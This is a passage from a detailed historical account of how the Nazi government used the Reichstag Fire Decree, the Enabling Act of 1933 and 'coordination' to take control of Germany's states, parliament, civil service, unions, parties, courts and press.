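Section 5 imposed the death penalty for seven crimes that had carried life imprisonment, including high treason, arson, causing explosions and damaging railways. It also permitted the death penalty for plotting to kill the president or a member of a government, for serious rioting with weapons, and for taking political hostages. Section 6 put the decree into force the same day.

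### How it differed from earlier emergency decrees

Raithel and Strenge show that Section 1 repeats a formula drafted in 1919, and that most of the earlier decrees that used it also ran "until further notice". Many histories instead treat the wording as a break with the republic's practice. They often follow Arnold Brecht, a former interior ministry official, who wrongly claimed in 1944 that Ebert's decrees had always protected detainees and that this decree was the first that did not.

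The protection Brecht had in mind came from a 1916 law. It required a judge to hear a detainee no later than the day after arrest, and it allowed the detainee to call a lawyer at any time and appeal to a complaints body. The emergency decrees of 1919 to 1921 included these rules. But Ebert's nationwide decree of September 1923 left them out for about three months, and the Berlin decree of July 1932 left them out altogether.

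| | 1919–1921 | September 1923 | July 1932 | February 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Districts and regions | Whole country | Berlin and Brandenburg | Whole country |
| Duration | Varied | Five months | Six days | Rights suspended until 1945 |
| Executive power | Army or civilian commissioners | Army | Army | Reich cabinet |
| Safeguards for detainees | Yes | None at first | None | None |
| Parliament when issued | In existence | In existence | Dissolved | Dissolved |

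Section 2 made the greatest change. Civilian commissioners had exercised emergency powers in 1920 and 1921, but only in particular regions. In 1933 the cabinet acquired these powers for the whole country and could direct the police without going through a general or commissioner. It could also remove a state government without asking the president, who alone had this power under the constitution. The preamble was also unusual in directing a general state of emergency against one political movement.

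In January 1924 the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, called a civilian state of emergency a blunt weapon. The police belonged to the states, so a Reich government without the army had few men to enforce its orders. Papen's seizure of Prussia in 1932 removed this weakness. By February 1933 the Nazis controlled the Prussian police and led the governments of several smaller states, and the SA was supplying auxiliary police. Hitler no longer needed the army, whose loyalty he had some reason to doubt, and Blomberg did not want to lend it to him. On 1 March Blomberg told his commanders that SA squads were killing people and that the army should observe "benevolent neutrality".

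The absence of soldiers also reassured the public. Newspapers compared the decree with the emergency of 1923, which had ended after five months. The *Frankfurter Zeitung* took comfort from the lack of special courts and expected ordinary judges to check the police. The government set up special courts three weeks later, under a decree from Brüning's chancellorship.

### Why the Reichstag never repealed the decree

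The Reichstag still had the right to demand the decree's repeal, but Hindenburg had dissolved it on 1 February, so there was no parliament to vote when the decree was issued on 28 February. When the next one met on 21 March, the government parties had a narrow majority, and the Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad.

Two days later the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which made even a successful vote for repeal worthless, because the cabinet could enact the same measures the next day as an ordinary law, over which the deputies had no such right of repeal. Raithel and Strenge consider this more important than the dissolution, since the Reichstag had also been dissolved when Hindenburg issued the Berlin decree in July 1932. That emergency ended within a week because the government chose to end it. In 1933 only Hitler's government could end the emergency, and it had no reason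 to.

### Arrests and protective custody

According to its preamble, the decree was meant to stop Communist violence. On 3 March Göring's ministry told the Prussian police that they could also use it against anyone who worked with the Communists or supported their aims, "even if only indirectly". That wording could cover almost any opponent on the left. The police later used the decree against church groups and opponents of vaccination.

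Police called detention under the decree "protective custody". The three-month limit on detention, the requirement to suspect an offence and the right to appeal to a local judge no longer applied. According to Stadtarchiv Göttingen, the authorities only had to find that someone had behaved in a way hostile to the state. They made that finding themselves, and the prisoner could not challenge it in court.

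*Mass arrests in 1933*, part of a history of the camps by Birkbeck, a London college, puts the number of people held in protective custody in Prussia in March and April 1933 at around 25,000. That figure covers only one state and probably understates how many people the Nazis detained there, because some Nazi units ignored even the rules on protective custody and abducted opponents. By the summer, an SA leader in Bavaria was complaining that "everybody is arresting everybody" without following the official procedure.

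Existing prisons could not hold so many people, so the SA and the police confined them in cellars, barracks and disused factories, where guards often tortured them. On 21 March the SA opened a camp in an old brewery at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. German History in Documents and Images' *Policing the Reich* includes an item dated 1 April, eleven days later, about the employment of prisoners at this "protective custody camp".

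Much of this violence was illegal even under the decree, which allowed detention but not beatings, torture or murder. Victims could rarely do anything about it, because their attackers were often auxiliary policemen and a complaint could lead to another arrest.

### The takeover of the states

On 5 March Germans elected a new Reichstag, and Prussians also elected a new state parliament, but neither vote gave the Nazis a claim to govern any other state. They nevertheless began removing the remaining independent state governments that evening. Frick appointed commissioners to take charge of the police in these states:

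| Date | States |
|---|---|
| 5 March | Hamburg |
| 6 March | Bremen, Lübeck, Hesse |
| 8 March | Baden, Württemberg, Saxony, Schaumburg-Lippe |
| 9 March | Bavaria |

The decree made intervention in a state depend on a breakdown of order, which the Nazis could cause whenever they chose. They used much the same method in each state. SA men gathered outside public buildings, raised swastika flags and demanded a Nazi police chief. Frick then declared that the state government could no longer guarantee public order and appointed a commissioner under Section 2. State governments could either give in and lose control of their police, or use the police against the SA and risk giving Frick the disorder he needed.

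Frick made the appointments from Berlin, much as he could have done under his original draft. Papen's amendment had no practical effect.

### Bavaria

Bavaria had the best chance of resisting. It was the largest state after Prussia, with its own police and a strong Catholic party, the Bavarian People's Party. In February, Bavarian politicians had threatened to arrest any Reich commissioner who crossed the border. Some also hoped to restore the monarchy under Crown Prince Rupprecht, which worried Papen. But Heinrich Held, the minister-president, had led a caretaker government without a majority since 1930.

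On 28 February Bavaria's mission in Berlin warned Held that the cabinet was preparing a nationwide state of emergency. Held telegraphed Hindenburg that there was no reason for one in Bavaria. That evening Hindenburg replied that he intended only a special decree against Communist activities. Frick assured Bavaria's representative that the decree was meant to avoid the need for commissioners. The next day Hitler summoned Held to Berlin.

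On 9 March armed SA men assembled in Munich. The SA leader Ernst Röhm, the SS leader Heinrich Himmler and the local party leader Adolf Wagner demanded that Held hand power to Franz von Epp, a retired general and Nazi deputy. Held and his cabinet refused. That evening Frick appointed Epp commissioner by telegram. Epp was already in Munich, so Held's government could not arrest him at the border.

Held could get little help from the president, the army or the courts. He protested to Hindenburg, whose office replied that the Reich government had acted within its powers and referred him to Hitler. The army in Munich had instructions from Berlin to stay out. A lawsuit would have taken months, and in the Prussian case the constitutional court had left the commissioner in control of the police. Held could have ordered the Bavarian police to resist, but they would have had to fight the SA without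 the army's help and with the Reich government against them.

That night SA men dragged the Bavarian interior minister, Karl Stützel, from his home and mistreated him. Held's government gave up office within a week. Epp put Himmler in charge of the Munich police, and on 22 March Himmler opened a concentration camp in a former munitions factory at Dachau. Bavarian state police guarded the first prisoners until the SS replaced them in April.

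## How parliament handed over the power to make law

On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Reichstag Fire Decree had already allowed the cabinet to imprison its opponents, but until then Hitler had still needed either a vote in the Reichstag or Hindenburg's signature to make law. Because the act amended the constitution, it required a two-thirds majority. The governing parties had only a little over half the seats, so they needed votes from other parties.

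### The election of 5 March

The cabinet discussed an enabling act at its first meeting, on the afternoon of 30 January. According to the minutes, which Morsey reprints, Hitler said that nobody could ban the six million people behind the Communist Party, and that a ban might set off a general strike. He preferred to hold an election. Hugenberg still wanted to ban the party, which would have given the government a majority without an election. The next day Papen proposed that this election should be the last and that Germany should never return to the parliamentary system. Hitler gave a binding promise to that effect.

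On 20 February Göring received about two dozen industrialists and bankers at his official residence. Hitler told them that private enterprise could not survive in a democracy. Göring added that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred. The banker Hjalmar Schacht then asked for three million reichsmarks for the governing parties' campaign. The guests pledged it, knowing from Göring's remarks that they were funding an end to elections. The money helped the Nazi party, which was short of funds after the campaigns of 1932, but nobody can say how many votes it won in the two weeks left before the election.

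Only the governing parties could campaign freely. Stormtroopers broke up Social Democratic meetings and attacked Centre Party meetings in Westphalia. In mid-February the authorities banned twenty Centre newspapers for criticising the government, and after the Reichstag fire the police arrested thousands of Communist officials. In Prussia the SA and SS men whom Göring had made auxiliary policemen monitored the polling.

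Turnout was nearly 89%. The Nazis won 17.3 million votes, 5.5 million more than in November, but this was still only 43.9% of the total. They took 288 of the 647 seats. Hugenberg's party, which ran under the name Black-White-Red Struggle Front, won 8.0% and 52 seats. Together the partners had 340 seats, 16 more than a majority. (Some tables give 341 because they add the single deputy of a farmers' league from Württemberg.)

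The Communists kept 81 seats, but the cabinet never meant to let their deputies sit. Hitler told his ministers on 7 March that they would not appear because they were in custody. Without them, the Nazis had a majority, with 288 of the remaining 566 deputies, so Hitler no longer needed his coalition partner, Hugenberg, to pass ordinary laws.

### Drafting the act

Frick's officials first modelled their draft on the enabling acts of 1923. On 15 March Frick read the cabinet a draft that would let it take the "measures" it thought necessary, even if they departed from the constitution. He wanted the power to last four years. *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Schneider, 1953) shows that the main clause copied the act of December 1923 almost word for word.

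The draft the cabinet approved on 20 March went much further. It gave the cabinet power to pass full laws instead of ordinances. It also covered the budget, government borrowing and treaties, which until then had needed the Reichstag's approval.

The conservative ministers had noticed that the president was left out of the plan for making laws. On 15 March Hugenberg asked whether Hindenburg would have a part in the new laws. Otto Meissner, Hindenburg's own state secretary, replied that this was unnecessary and that the president would not ask for it. A justice ministry letter to Papen the next day records that he and Gürtner both thought the president's authority indispensable. On 20 March the cabinet, including both men, approved a draft under which the chancellor, not the president, signed the laws. The minutes record no objection on this point.

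Schwerin von Krosigk, the finance minister, later wrote that he and Johannes Popitz, who ran the Prussian finance ministry, had tried to keep the budget and borrowing out of the act. But Schneider found in the minutes that Popitz had proposed the wording that brought them in. Schwerin von Krosigk also remembered Hitler saying that the parties had asked for no restrictions, so the cabinet need not be stricter than they were. His memoir is self-serving about the budget and may be self-serving here too. But the conservative majority in the cabinet, which Papen had expected to restrain Hitler, approved the draft.

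### The bargain with the Centre Party

Hitler wanted the Centre's votes partly for appearances. He told the cabinet that the party's consent would raise the government's prestige abroad. On 7 March, Göring had suggested telling the Centre that all its civil servants would lose their posts unless the party voted for the act.

Ludwig Kaas, the Centre's leader, met Hitler on 20 March and again on 22 March, with two colleagues. At the second meeting he asked for President Hindenburg to have a part in the new laws, for a small committee to discuss them in advance, and for a list of subjects that the act would not touch. Hitler said that Hindenburg could dismiss him at any time, and promised to give way if the president objected to a measure. He also promised that he would not use the act on schools or the churches, that judges would stay irremovable, that the states would continue to exist, and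 that civil servants would not suffer for belonging to the Centre. He accepted the committee, provided no "Marxists" sat on it. He also told Kaas that if the act failed, he would declare a state emergency and carry out the same measures.

The Centre wrote down what it wanted Hitler to say in public and sent him the text that night. He used much of it in his speech the next day, but with changes, which Morsey shows by printing the requests and the speech side by side. The Centre had asked him to deny that the government meant to interfere with the independence of judges, but Hitler said that since judges could not be removed, they would have to be "elastic" in their verdicts for the good of society. The Centre had also asked for equality before the law for everyone who supported the state, and Hitler promised it to those who did not withhold their support from the government. The speech as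 Morsey prints it contains nothing about the committee the Centre had requested, though one did meet a few times that spring, without effect.

Kaas also expected a letter. Heinrich Brüning, the former chancellor and now a Centre deputy, wrote after the war that the letter was to promise to repeal the parts of the Reichstag Fire Decree that restricted civil liberties. In his account, Hitler and Frick approved the text orally and said the signed letter would arrive before the bill's second reading ended. When it did not, they assured Kaas that a messenger had already left it at the opera house where the Reichstag was meeting, but it never came.

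Schneider accepts that such talks took place but doubts Brüning's timing. Kaas announced his party's support during the first reading, and the second and third readings together took about four minutes, which left too little time to negotiate between them. Schneider thinks the talks more probably took place during the three-hour break after Hitler's speech. The party's minutes from those days confirm that Kaas wanted Hitler's assurances in a form he could show to the public, but not that Hitler had agreed to repeal any part of the decree. The main evidence for that agreement is Brüning's account, and he was defending his own vote.

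Brüning also described an attempt to get the same protection through an amendment to restore civil liberties. Ernst Oberfohren, who led Hugenberg's deputies, suggested the amendment, and his party was to propose it. The plan collapsed when 22 of the party's deputies threatened to join the Nazis.

### The new attendance rules

Under Article 76, two thirds of all deputies, or 432 of 647, had to be present for the vote, so the opposition might have been able to stop the act by staying away. Frick and Göring considered this danger in cabinet weeks beforehand.

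One way to reach a two-thirds majority was to leave the Communists out of the count. On 15 March, Frick calculated that two thirds of the remaining 566 deputies would be only 378. But he advised against formally cancelling the Communists' seats. Whether the government could leave them out of the count without cancelling their seats is part of the dispute over the act's validity.

The other answer was a change in the Reichstag's rules of procedure, which the governing parties proposed on 21 March. A deputy who missed a sitting without leave could now lose the right to attend for up to sixty sitting days. Any deputy who could be excluded in this way counted as present. Göring, as president of the Reichstag, decided who had leave. Read literally, the rule allowed him to count deputies as present while they were in prison.

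Paul Löbe, a Social Democrat who had been Reichstag president for most of the 1920s, objected in committee that the change was meant to make a boycott useless. The Nazi who reported for the committee confirmed this to the full house and said there was no reason to hide it. The Social Democrats also argued that the change amended the constitution. Johannes Bell of the Centre answered that his party could safely agree because some other body would have to decide that question, but no other body ever did. The Reichstag adopted the change at the start of the sitting on 23 March.

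The following figures show what a boycott could have done, based on the 538 deputies who voted that day and assuming that all deputies not boycotting still attended.

| Parties staying away | Deputies left | Quorum of 432 | Quorum of 378 | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 538 | Met | Met | Met |
| Social Democrats | 444 | Met | Met | Met |
| Social Democrats and Bavarian People's Party | 425 | Not met | Met | Met |
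| Social Democrats and Centre | 372 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| All three | 353 | Not met | Not met | Met |

The Social Democrats could not have stopped the act alone under any of these rules. With the Centre they could have, even if Göring left the Communists out of the count. Under the new rule, a boycott would have hurt the opposition, because absent deputies could still be counted toward the quorum but could not vote no. If the Social Democrats, the Centre and the Bavarian People's Party had all stayed away, the remaining 353 deputies could have passed the act unanimously, but if all three had attended and voted no, it would have fallen six votes short.

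The Social Democrats considered leaving, as Josef Felder, one of their deputies, recalled in an account reprinted in SPD Stuttgart's *Otto Wels*. Karl Höltermann, who led the republican defence league, wanted to send Göring a sharp resolution and go home. Party chairman Otto Wels and Kurt Schumacher opposed him, and the majority decided to attend.

### The session of 23 March

The Reichstag met in the Kroll Opera House because its own building had burned. SA and SS men surrounded the opera house, and SA men stood inside the chamber. The Communists were absent, and so were 26 of the 120 Social Democrats. Most of those 26 were in prison or had fled. The Social Democrats had asked the Reichstag to order the release of ten named deputies. The majority refused. The Centre abstained, saying it did not know which of the ten faced criminal charges.

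Hitler spoke for most of an hour. He said that the act threatened neither the Reichstag nor the Reichsrat and left the president's rights untouched. Because the government had a majority, he said, it would seldom need the new power. He ended by telling the deputies to choose between peace and war.

The sitting then stopped for three hours, and the Centre's deputies met to decide. That morning Kaas had declined to recommend a vote either way but had warned of unpleasant consequences for the party if it refused. Brüning had called the act the most monstrous demand ever made of a parliament. The group held a trial vote, with 57 in favour, 9 against and 5 abstentions, according to a deputy's handwritten note discovered long afterwards. After more discussion the minority agreed to vote with the majority for the sake of the party's future.

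When the sitting resumed, Wels gave the only speech against the act. He argued that because the government had won a majority, it could govern by the constitution and was therefore obliged to. He said that elected deputies had never had so little control over public affairs in the Reichstag's history. His best-known sentence was about his own party: "Freedom and life can be taken from us, but not honour." Hitler returned to the rostrum and told the Social Democrats that he did not want their votes. Kaas and the speakers for the smaller parties then announced that they would vote yes. The liberal State Party said that the bill lacked safeguards for basic rights, but its five deputies still voted for it. One of them was Theodor Heuss, later the first president of West Germany.

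| Party | Seats | For | Against | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi party | 288 | 288 | 0 | 0 |
| German National People's Party | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre Party | 73 | 72 | 0 | 1 |
| Bavarian People's Party | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Five small parties | 14 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Social Democrats | 120 | 0 | 94 | 26 |
| Communists | 81 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| Total | 647 | 444 | 94 | 109 |

The Reichsrat approved the act unanimously the same evening. On 15 March Meissner had still thought the Reichsrat might cause difficulties, but by then Frick's commissioners had taken control in the states that did not already have Nazi governments.

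### How close the vote was

The act's majority was less secure than its 83% of the votes cast suggests. If the absent deputies had all attended and voted no, the act would have needed 432 votes. It had 444, so 13 of its supporters could then have defeated it by voting no or abstaining, since Article 76 required two thirds of the deputies present to agree. In the Centre's trial vote, 14 deputies had declined to support it.

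The arrests removed that possibility. With 538 deputies in the hall, the act needed only 359 votes. If all 72 Centre deputies had voted no, it would still have passed with 372. The Centre and the Bavarian People's Party together could have stopped it, because without their 91 votes it would have had only 353. If all 26 missing Social Democrats had been able to vote, the threshold would have risen to 376, and the Centre could have defeated the act without the Bavarians.

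The coalition's 340 deputies were 92 short of two thirds of the whole Reichstag, 38 short without the Communists, and 19 short among those who voted. Some accounts instead say that Hitler was 31 votes short. German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* gives this figure for the position after the government had eliminated the Communists, but does not explain it. The figure may also leave out the ten Social Democrats whose release their party had requested, since two thirds of the remaining 556 deputies is 371. Or it may start from the gap of 38 and count seven liberal deputies as certain supporters. Both explanations are guesses, so the three simple counts are safer to use.

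If the Reichstag had rejected the Enabling Act, Hitler would still have needed Hindenburg's signature for every measure the Reichstag did not pass. Hindenburg could have withheld it or dismissed him, as he had dismissed earlier chancellors. Hitler would also have been unable to claim that parliament had given him his powers, a claim that reassured many officials and judges. Rejecting the act would not have restored the republic, because Hindenburg had signed twenty emergency decrees between 30 January and 23 March and could have signed more.

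### Why the Centre voted yes

The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff, in *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), compares this vote with one in France. In July 1940, after the German victory, the French parliament met at Vichy and gave Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers by 569 votes to 80. Ermakoff uses letters, minutes and later testimony to reconstruct what the deputies in both countries believed at the time. He finds each of three common explanations for the votes incomplete or misleading: that the deputies were frightened, that they misjudged what would follow, or that they sympathised with the new rulers.

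The German documents support much of this. In letters home before the vote, Eugen Bolz of the Centre told his wife that whatever they did would be disastrous, and Wiedemann, a deputy of the Bavarian People's Party, compared the decision to signing one's own death sentence. Both voted yes. Neither miscalculation nor sympathy with the Nazis explains much about their votes. Coercion was real, but the Social Democrats faced worse threats in the same hall, and all 94 of them voted no.

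Ermakoff's own explanation begins with the deputies' uncertainty about one another. A deputy who opposed the act did not want to do so alone, because he would be exposed to revenge and would achieve nothing. If many refused together, each would run less risk and they might win. Each deputy's choice therefore depended on what he thought the others would do, so deputies looked for clues in private conversations, in the behaviour of those who had already committed themselves, and in their leaders' public statements. Ermakoff calls the result "alignment". A group can give away its power although many of its members dislike the decision, because none of them sees enough others ready to refuse.

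The Centre's meeting fits this description well. Kaas gave no recommendation but made refusal sound hopeless. The 14 doubters then saw from the trial vote how few they were, and gave in within hours.

However, the comparison with the Social Democrats is weaker evidence against coercion than it looks. Hitler had told the Centre that its officials and schools would be safe, while he meant to destroy the Social Democrats however they voted. Only the Centre seemed to have anything to gain by voting yes, so fear may have swayed the Centre but not the Social Democrats, even though both were afraid.

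Other historians put more weight on what the Centre hoped to gain. Klaus Scholder argued that Hitler offered Kaas a treaty between Germany and the Vatican, which the Church had wanted for years, and that this offer decided the Centre's vote. Konrad Repgen disputed this. The Bundestag, today's German parliament, says in a fact sheet that the government did hold out the prospect of such a treaty. The Centre's minutes for 20 to 23 March mention treaties with the Church only in assurances that the act would not affect them. The government could have made an offer outside those meetings, so the minutes do not settle the question.

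Reviewers have both praised and criticised the book. Understanding Society's *Non-action in times of catastrophe* (2019), a social science blog post, calls it rigorous and important. *Interest, Collusion, and Alignment* (2016), a critical evaluation, says its theory is meant for political crises and breakdowns of all kinds. That is a broad scope for a theory based on two cases, in both of which parliament gave way. The theory is also better at explaining how the last 14 Centre deputies came round than why 57 were already in favour. The trial vote would look the same whether those 57 had been watching one another for days or had decided separately that Kaas was right and refusal was pointless.

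### What the act said

The act has five short articles. Article 1 let the cabinet pass laws, including the budget and laws on borrowing. Article 2 let these laws depart from the constitution as long as they did not affect the Reichstag and the Reichsrat as institutions, and it left the president's rights unaffected. Under Article 3, the chancellor signed and published the laws, and the constitution's whole chapter on legislation, including the Reichsrat's right to object and the provisions for a popular vote on a law, no longer applied to them. Article 4 removed parliament's role in treaties. Under Article 5, the act would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced "the present" one.

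On paper this left five limits. None of them named anyone who could enforce it, and all five failed.

**The Reichsrat.** The cabinet abolished it by a law of February 1934, less than a year after promising to leave it alone.

Article 2 of the Enabling Act said the president's rights were unaffected, but Article 3 took away his part in signing laws. An earlier draft from Frick's ministry would have protected the presidency as an institution, along with the two chambers, but the final text protected the president's "rights" rather than the office. When Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler took over the office.

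The Reichstag survived, but the Enabling Act protected neither its parties nor its role in making law. By the end of 1933 every deputy was a Nazi or a guest on the Nazi list, and the Reichstag passed only a handful of laws in the next eleven years.

The act of October 1923 had lapsed when a party left the coalition. On 15 March 1933 Frick considered a similar condition for the new act, tying it to the cabinet's "present composition". Under the final wording, the act would instead lapse if another government replaced the present one. The Centre saw the problem on 22 March and wanted to clarify which persons the phrase covered, but the text stayed as it was. When Hugenberg resigned in June and his party dissolved, the wording Frick had considered would have ended the act. The final wording allowed Hitler to say that his government was still in office.

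The Enabling Act had a four-year term, but the Reichstag extended it in January 1937 and again in January 1939. By then, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Verlängerung des „Ermächtigungsgesetzes“*, the Reichstag consisted entirely of Nazis and served mainly to give an appearance of legitimacy. In May 1943 Hitler issued his own decree extending the cabinet's power to make law, without asking the Reichstag. The Allies repealed the act in September 1945.

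## How states, officials, unions, parties, courts and press were brought under control

Under the Enabling Act, Hitler's cabinet could pass a law against any institution it wanted to control. It used laws to take control of the states, the civil service, the courts and the press. But it destroyed the trade unions without a law, and most of the political parties dissolved themselves under threat. The Nazis called this process *Gleichschaltung*, or "coordination". According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, it extended to professional organisations, social clubs and children's leisure activities.

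### The states

Frick's commissioners had taken over the police in the last independent states by 9 March, but the states still had elected parliaments and made their own laws. On 31 March the cabinet passed the first coordination law. It dissolved every state parliament except Prussia's, which voters had just elected. It then redistributed the seats without a new election, according to how each state had voted in the Reichstag election of 5 March, excluding Communist votes. Seats on town and district councils were reallocated in the same way. State governments could now make laws without their parliaments, much as Hitler's cabinet could nationally. The law also cancelled the Communists' seats in the Reichstag, a step Frick had advised against before the vote on the Enabling Act.

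Hamburg's new parliament first met on 10 May, under SA supervision, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The So-Called Coordination*.

A second law, on 7 April, put a Reich governor over each state. The president appointed the governors on the chancellor's recommendation, and most were regional leaders of the Nazi party. A governor could appoint and dismiss the head of the state government, dissolve the state parliament, issue state laws, and appoint officials and judges. In Prussia Hitler took these powers himself and soon passed them to Göring, who became Prussia's minister-president. Papen therefore lost his post as commissioner for Prussia.

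On 30 January 1934 the Reichstag unanimously passed a law "for the reconstruction of the Reich". It abolished the state parliaments, transferred the states' sovereign powers to the national government and placed the governors under Frick's ministry. It also let the cabinet make new constitutional law, which appeared to remove the Enabling Act's protection of the Reichsrat. The cabinet abolished the Reichsrat on 14 February.

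The legislation took ten and a half months, but the states could hardly resist it after the first week of March 1933, when they lost control of their police. By 1934 the ministers who could have objected in the Reichsrat owed their posts to the governors.

### The civil service

In March, SA and SS men occupied town halls, detained court officials and forced mayors to resign, as Rossol and Ziemann describe in *Ausnahmerecht, Gewalt und Selbstgleichschaltung* (2023). The interior ministry feared it would soon have no working administration if local Nazis kept removing officials as they pleased. On 7 April the cabinet passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which put the ministries in charge of dismissals. The historian Jane Caplan finds that the interior ministry welcomed the law because it gave the bureaucracy control of the party's indiscriminate purge.

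The civil service law allowed the authorities to dismiss officials even when existing law gave no grounds for it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* gives the text and figures for the 6,560 judges, prosecutors and ministry officials in Prussia's justice administration.

| Section | Officials covered | Consequence | Removed from Prussian justice |
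|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Appointed since November 1918 without the usual qualifications | Dismissal, normally without a pension | Not given |
| 3 | "Non-Aryans" | Retirement | 128 |
| 4 | Those whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty | Dismissal on three quarters of their pension | 100 |
| 5 | Anyone | Transfer, possibly to a lower rank | Not given |
| 6 | Those whose posts the government wanted to cut | Retirement | 192 |

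The 420 people listed as removed made up about 6% of the total. Retirement often amounted to dismissal, because officials removed under Sections 3 and 4 received no pension if they had served less than ten years. An order issued four days after the law counted anyone with one Jewish grandparent as "non-Aryan". According to German History in Documents and Images' *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* (1933), officials could not appeal, and the authorities had until 30 September to notify everyone affected. Some of the drafters saw the law as a brief exception, after which officials would regain their usual protections, but the government extended the deadline several times.

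President Hindenburg obtained the only important concession. He wrote to Hitler to protest the dismissal of Jewish war veterans, and Hitler sent a deferential reply, reprinted in Facing History & Ourselves' *"Restoring" Germany's Civil Service*. The law then exempted Jews who had fought at the front, who had lost a father or son in the war, or who had been officials since before August 1914. The interior ministry had readily accepted the exemptions because it assumed that few Jews had served. About 96,000 had, according to the Jewish veterans' association, and many officials kept their posts until the government removed them in 1935, after Hindenburg's death.

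Civil servants put up little organised resistance. On 24 February, six weeks before the civil service law was enacted, the Prussian officials' federation told the government that it understood the special needs of the state at such a time.

### The unions

The Nazis did badly in the spring 1933 elections to the works councils, the bodies that represented employees in each firm. From March, SA men and members of the Nazi factory organisation entered workplaces, threw out elected representatives and took their posts. O'Byrne describes the labour ministry's response in *'Self-Coordination' and Its Origins*. Johannes Krohn, a senior official there since 1920, did not try to stop the purge but drafted a law that put state authorities in charge of it. They could suspend works council elections, remove members who were "hostile to the state" and fill some of the vacancies. The cabinet discussed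 the law on 24 March and issued it in early April.

The leaders of the Social Democratic unions tried to save their organisation by distancing themselves from the party. The government made 1 May a public holiday, which the labour movement had long demanded, and the union leaders urged their members to join the official celebrations. On the morning of 2 May, SA and SS men occupied union buildings and newspaper offices across Germany. They arrested and beat union officials, and murdered four of them in Duisburg.

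A Nazi party committee under Robert Ley had planned the attack on the unions, which took a day and met almost no resistance. No law had dissolved the unions, but the police did not interfere. In 1920 a general strike had helped defeat an armed coup, but in 1933 millions of workers were unemployed and many activists who might have led a strike were in custody. The remaining unions submitted to Ley within days, and on 6 May the Nazis announced a new organisation for workers and employers, the German Labour Front. On 19 May the cabinet gave state-appointed "trustees of labour" the power to regulate wages.

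### The parties

The Communist Party had already lost many of its local leaders. Rossol and Ziemann report that the police and SA arrested 8,000 of its functionaries in the Rhineland and the Ruhr alone.

Part of the Social Democratic leadership went into exile in Prague. The deputies who stayed behind voted for Hitler's foreign policy declaration on 17 May, partly in the hope of protecting colleagues in prison. But on 22 June Frick relied on the Reichstag Fire Decree to order the state governments to stop all the party's political activity.

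All the other parties dissolved themselves between 27 June and 5 July. Hugenberg's German National People's Party was the first to do so, although it still belonged to the governing coalition. Police had closed its paramilitary groups a week earlier, and Hitler agreed to release its imprisoned members. Police arrested some 2,000 officials and supporters of the Bavarian People's Party, which dissolved on 4 July. The Centre Party followed a day later. It had lost the Church's support because the Vatican was about to sign a treaty with Germany that barred priests from party politics.

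On 14 July the cabinet made the Nazi party the only legal party and set a penalty of up to three years in prison for maintaining or founding another. No rival parties remained by then. The Centre had voted for the Enabling Act but survived for little more than three months afterwards.

### The courts

The government left most judges in place and moved political cases to new courts. A decree of 21 March set up special courts, at least one for each higher court district. They tried offences under the Reichstag Fire Decree and under a second decree of 21 March, which punished statements that damaged the government or its reputation. The courts could refuse to hear evidence they thought unnecessary, and defendants could not appeal against their verdicts. The republic had also used special courts against political violence in its first and last years. The government called the new courts temporary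 but, as O'Byrne notes, set no date for abolishing them.

Franz Schlegelberger, state secretary in the justice ministry, presented both decrees to the cabinet. Two weeks earlier he had told Hitler that executing van der Lubbe under a retroactive law would be unworthy of a civilised nation. On 24 March, the day after the Enabling Act passed, he presented that law, which his officials had drafted.

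Some of the pressure on judges was physical. On 11 March SA men stormed the courts in Breslau and drove out Jewish judges and lawyers. In a rare collective protest, the city's judges suspended court business for several days. The protest did not reverse the expulsions, and when the courts reopened, the police admitted only 17 Jewish lawyers. Eight days after the attack, the national judges' association declared its confidence in the new government.

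In December 1933 the supreme court acquitted van der Lubbe's co-defendants. Hitler did not punish the judges, but the police kept the acquitted men in custody, and in April 1934 the cabinet moved treason cases from the supreme court to a new People's Court. Only two of the five judges in each case had to be professionals. Hitler appointed all the judges, and the lay judges came mainly from the party, the SA, the SS and the armed forces. Defendants had no right of appeal.

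### The press

The February decrees had already allowed the police to close the Communist and Social Democratic newspapers, well over a hundred in all. Most of the remaining papers belonged to private owners, many of them conservative, and the government brought these under control by regulating journalists.

The Editors' Law of 4 October 1933 turned journalism into a public office. From January 1934, only people on an official register could work as editors. As a rule they had to be of "Aryan" descent and could not be married to a "non-Aryan". They also had to keep anything that might weaken Germany out of their papers, and could lose their registration if they broke the rules. The law made editors responsible for content instead of publishers, so owners had little say in what their papers printed. Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry told journalists at daily press conferences in Berlin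 what to report and how. At least 1,300 journalists are thought to have lost their profession.

The journalists' own association had elected Hitler's press chief, Otto Dietrich, as its chairman on 30 April, five months before the law. According to Rossol and Ziemann, conservative and liberal newspapers had also largely accepted the SA's violence that spring because they thought its main victims, the Communists and Social Democrats, were the right targets.

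### Self-coordination: the lawyers' association

Historians use "self-coordination" for changes that people and organisations made without a legal order to do so. The German Bar Association, which had about 15,000 members, shows how this worked and why it is hard to call it simply voluntary. Jarausch (2012), in *The Perils of Professionalism*, reconstructs the sequence:

1. In March 1933 prominent Jewish and democratic lawyers resigned from the association's boards. No law required this.
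2. Roland Freisler, a Nazi lawyer, gave the association an ultimatum. Hans Frank, who led the Nazi lawyers' league, offered reassurances, and a Nazi sympathiser inside the association also worked for a merger.
3. On 18 May the delegates voted to join the Nazi league as a body. They hoped that their association would survive intact inside it.
4. In December the league dissolved the association, squandered its considerable assets and took over its newsletter.

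The state had ordered only part of the change. A law of 7 April allowed it to withdraw Jewish lawyers' licences, but the lawyers' organisations expelled "undesirable" members on their own initiative. The delegates acted under threat but also thought they were getting something in return. *German Lawyers and the State in the Weimar Republic* (2011) describes leaders who let younger Nazi activists replace them, with only minor delays and some gestures of solidarity from the regional lawyers' chambers.

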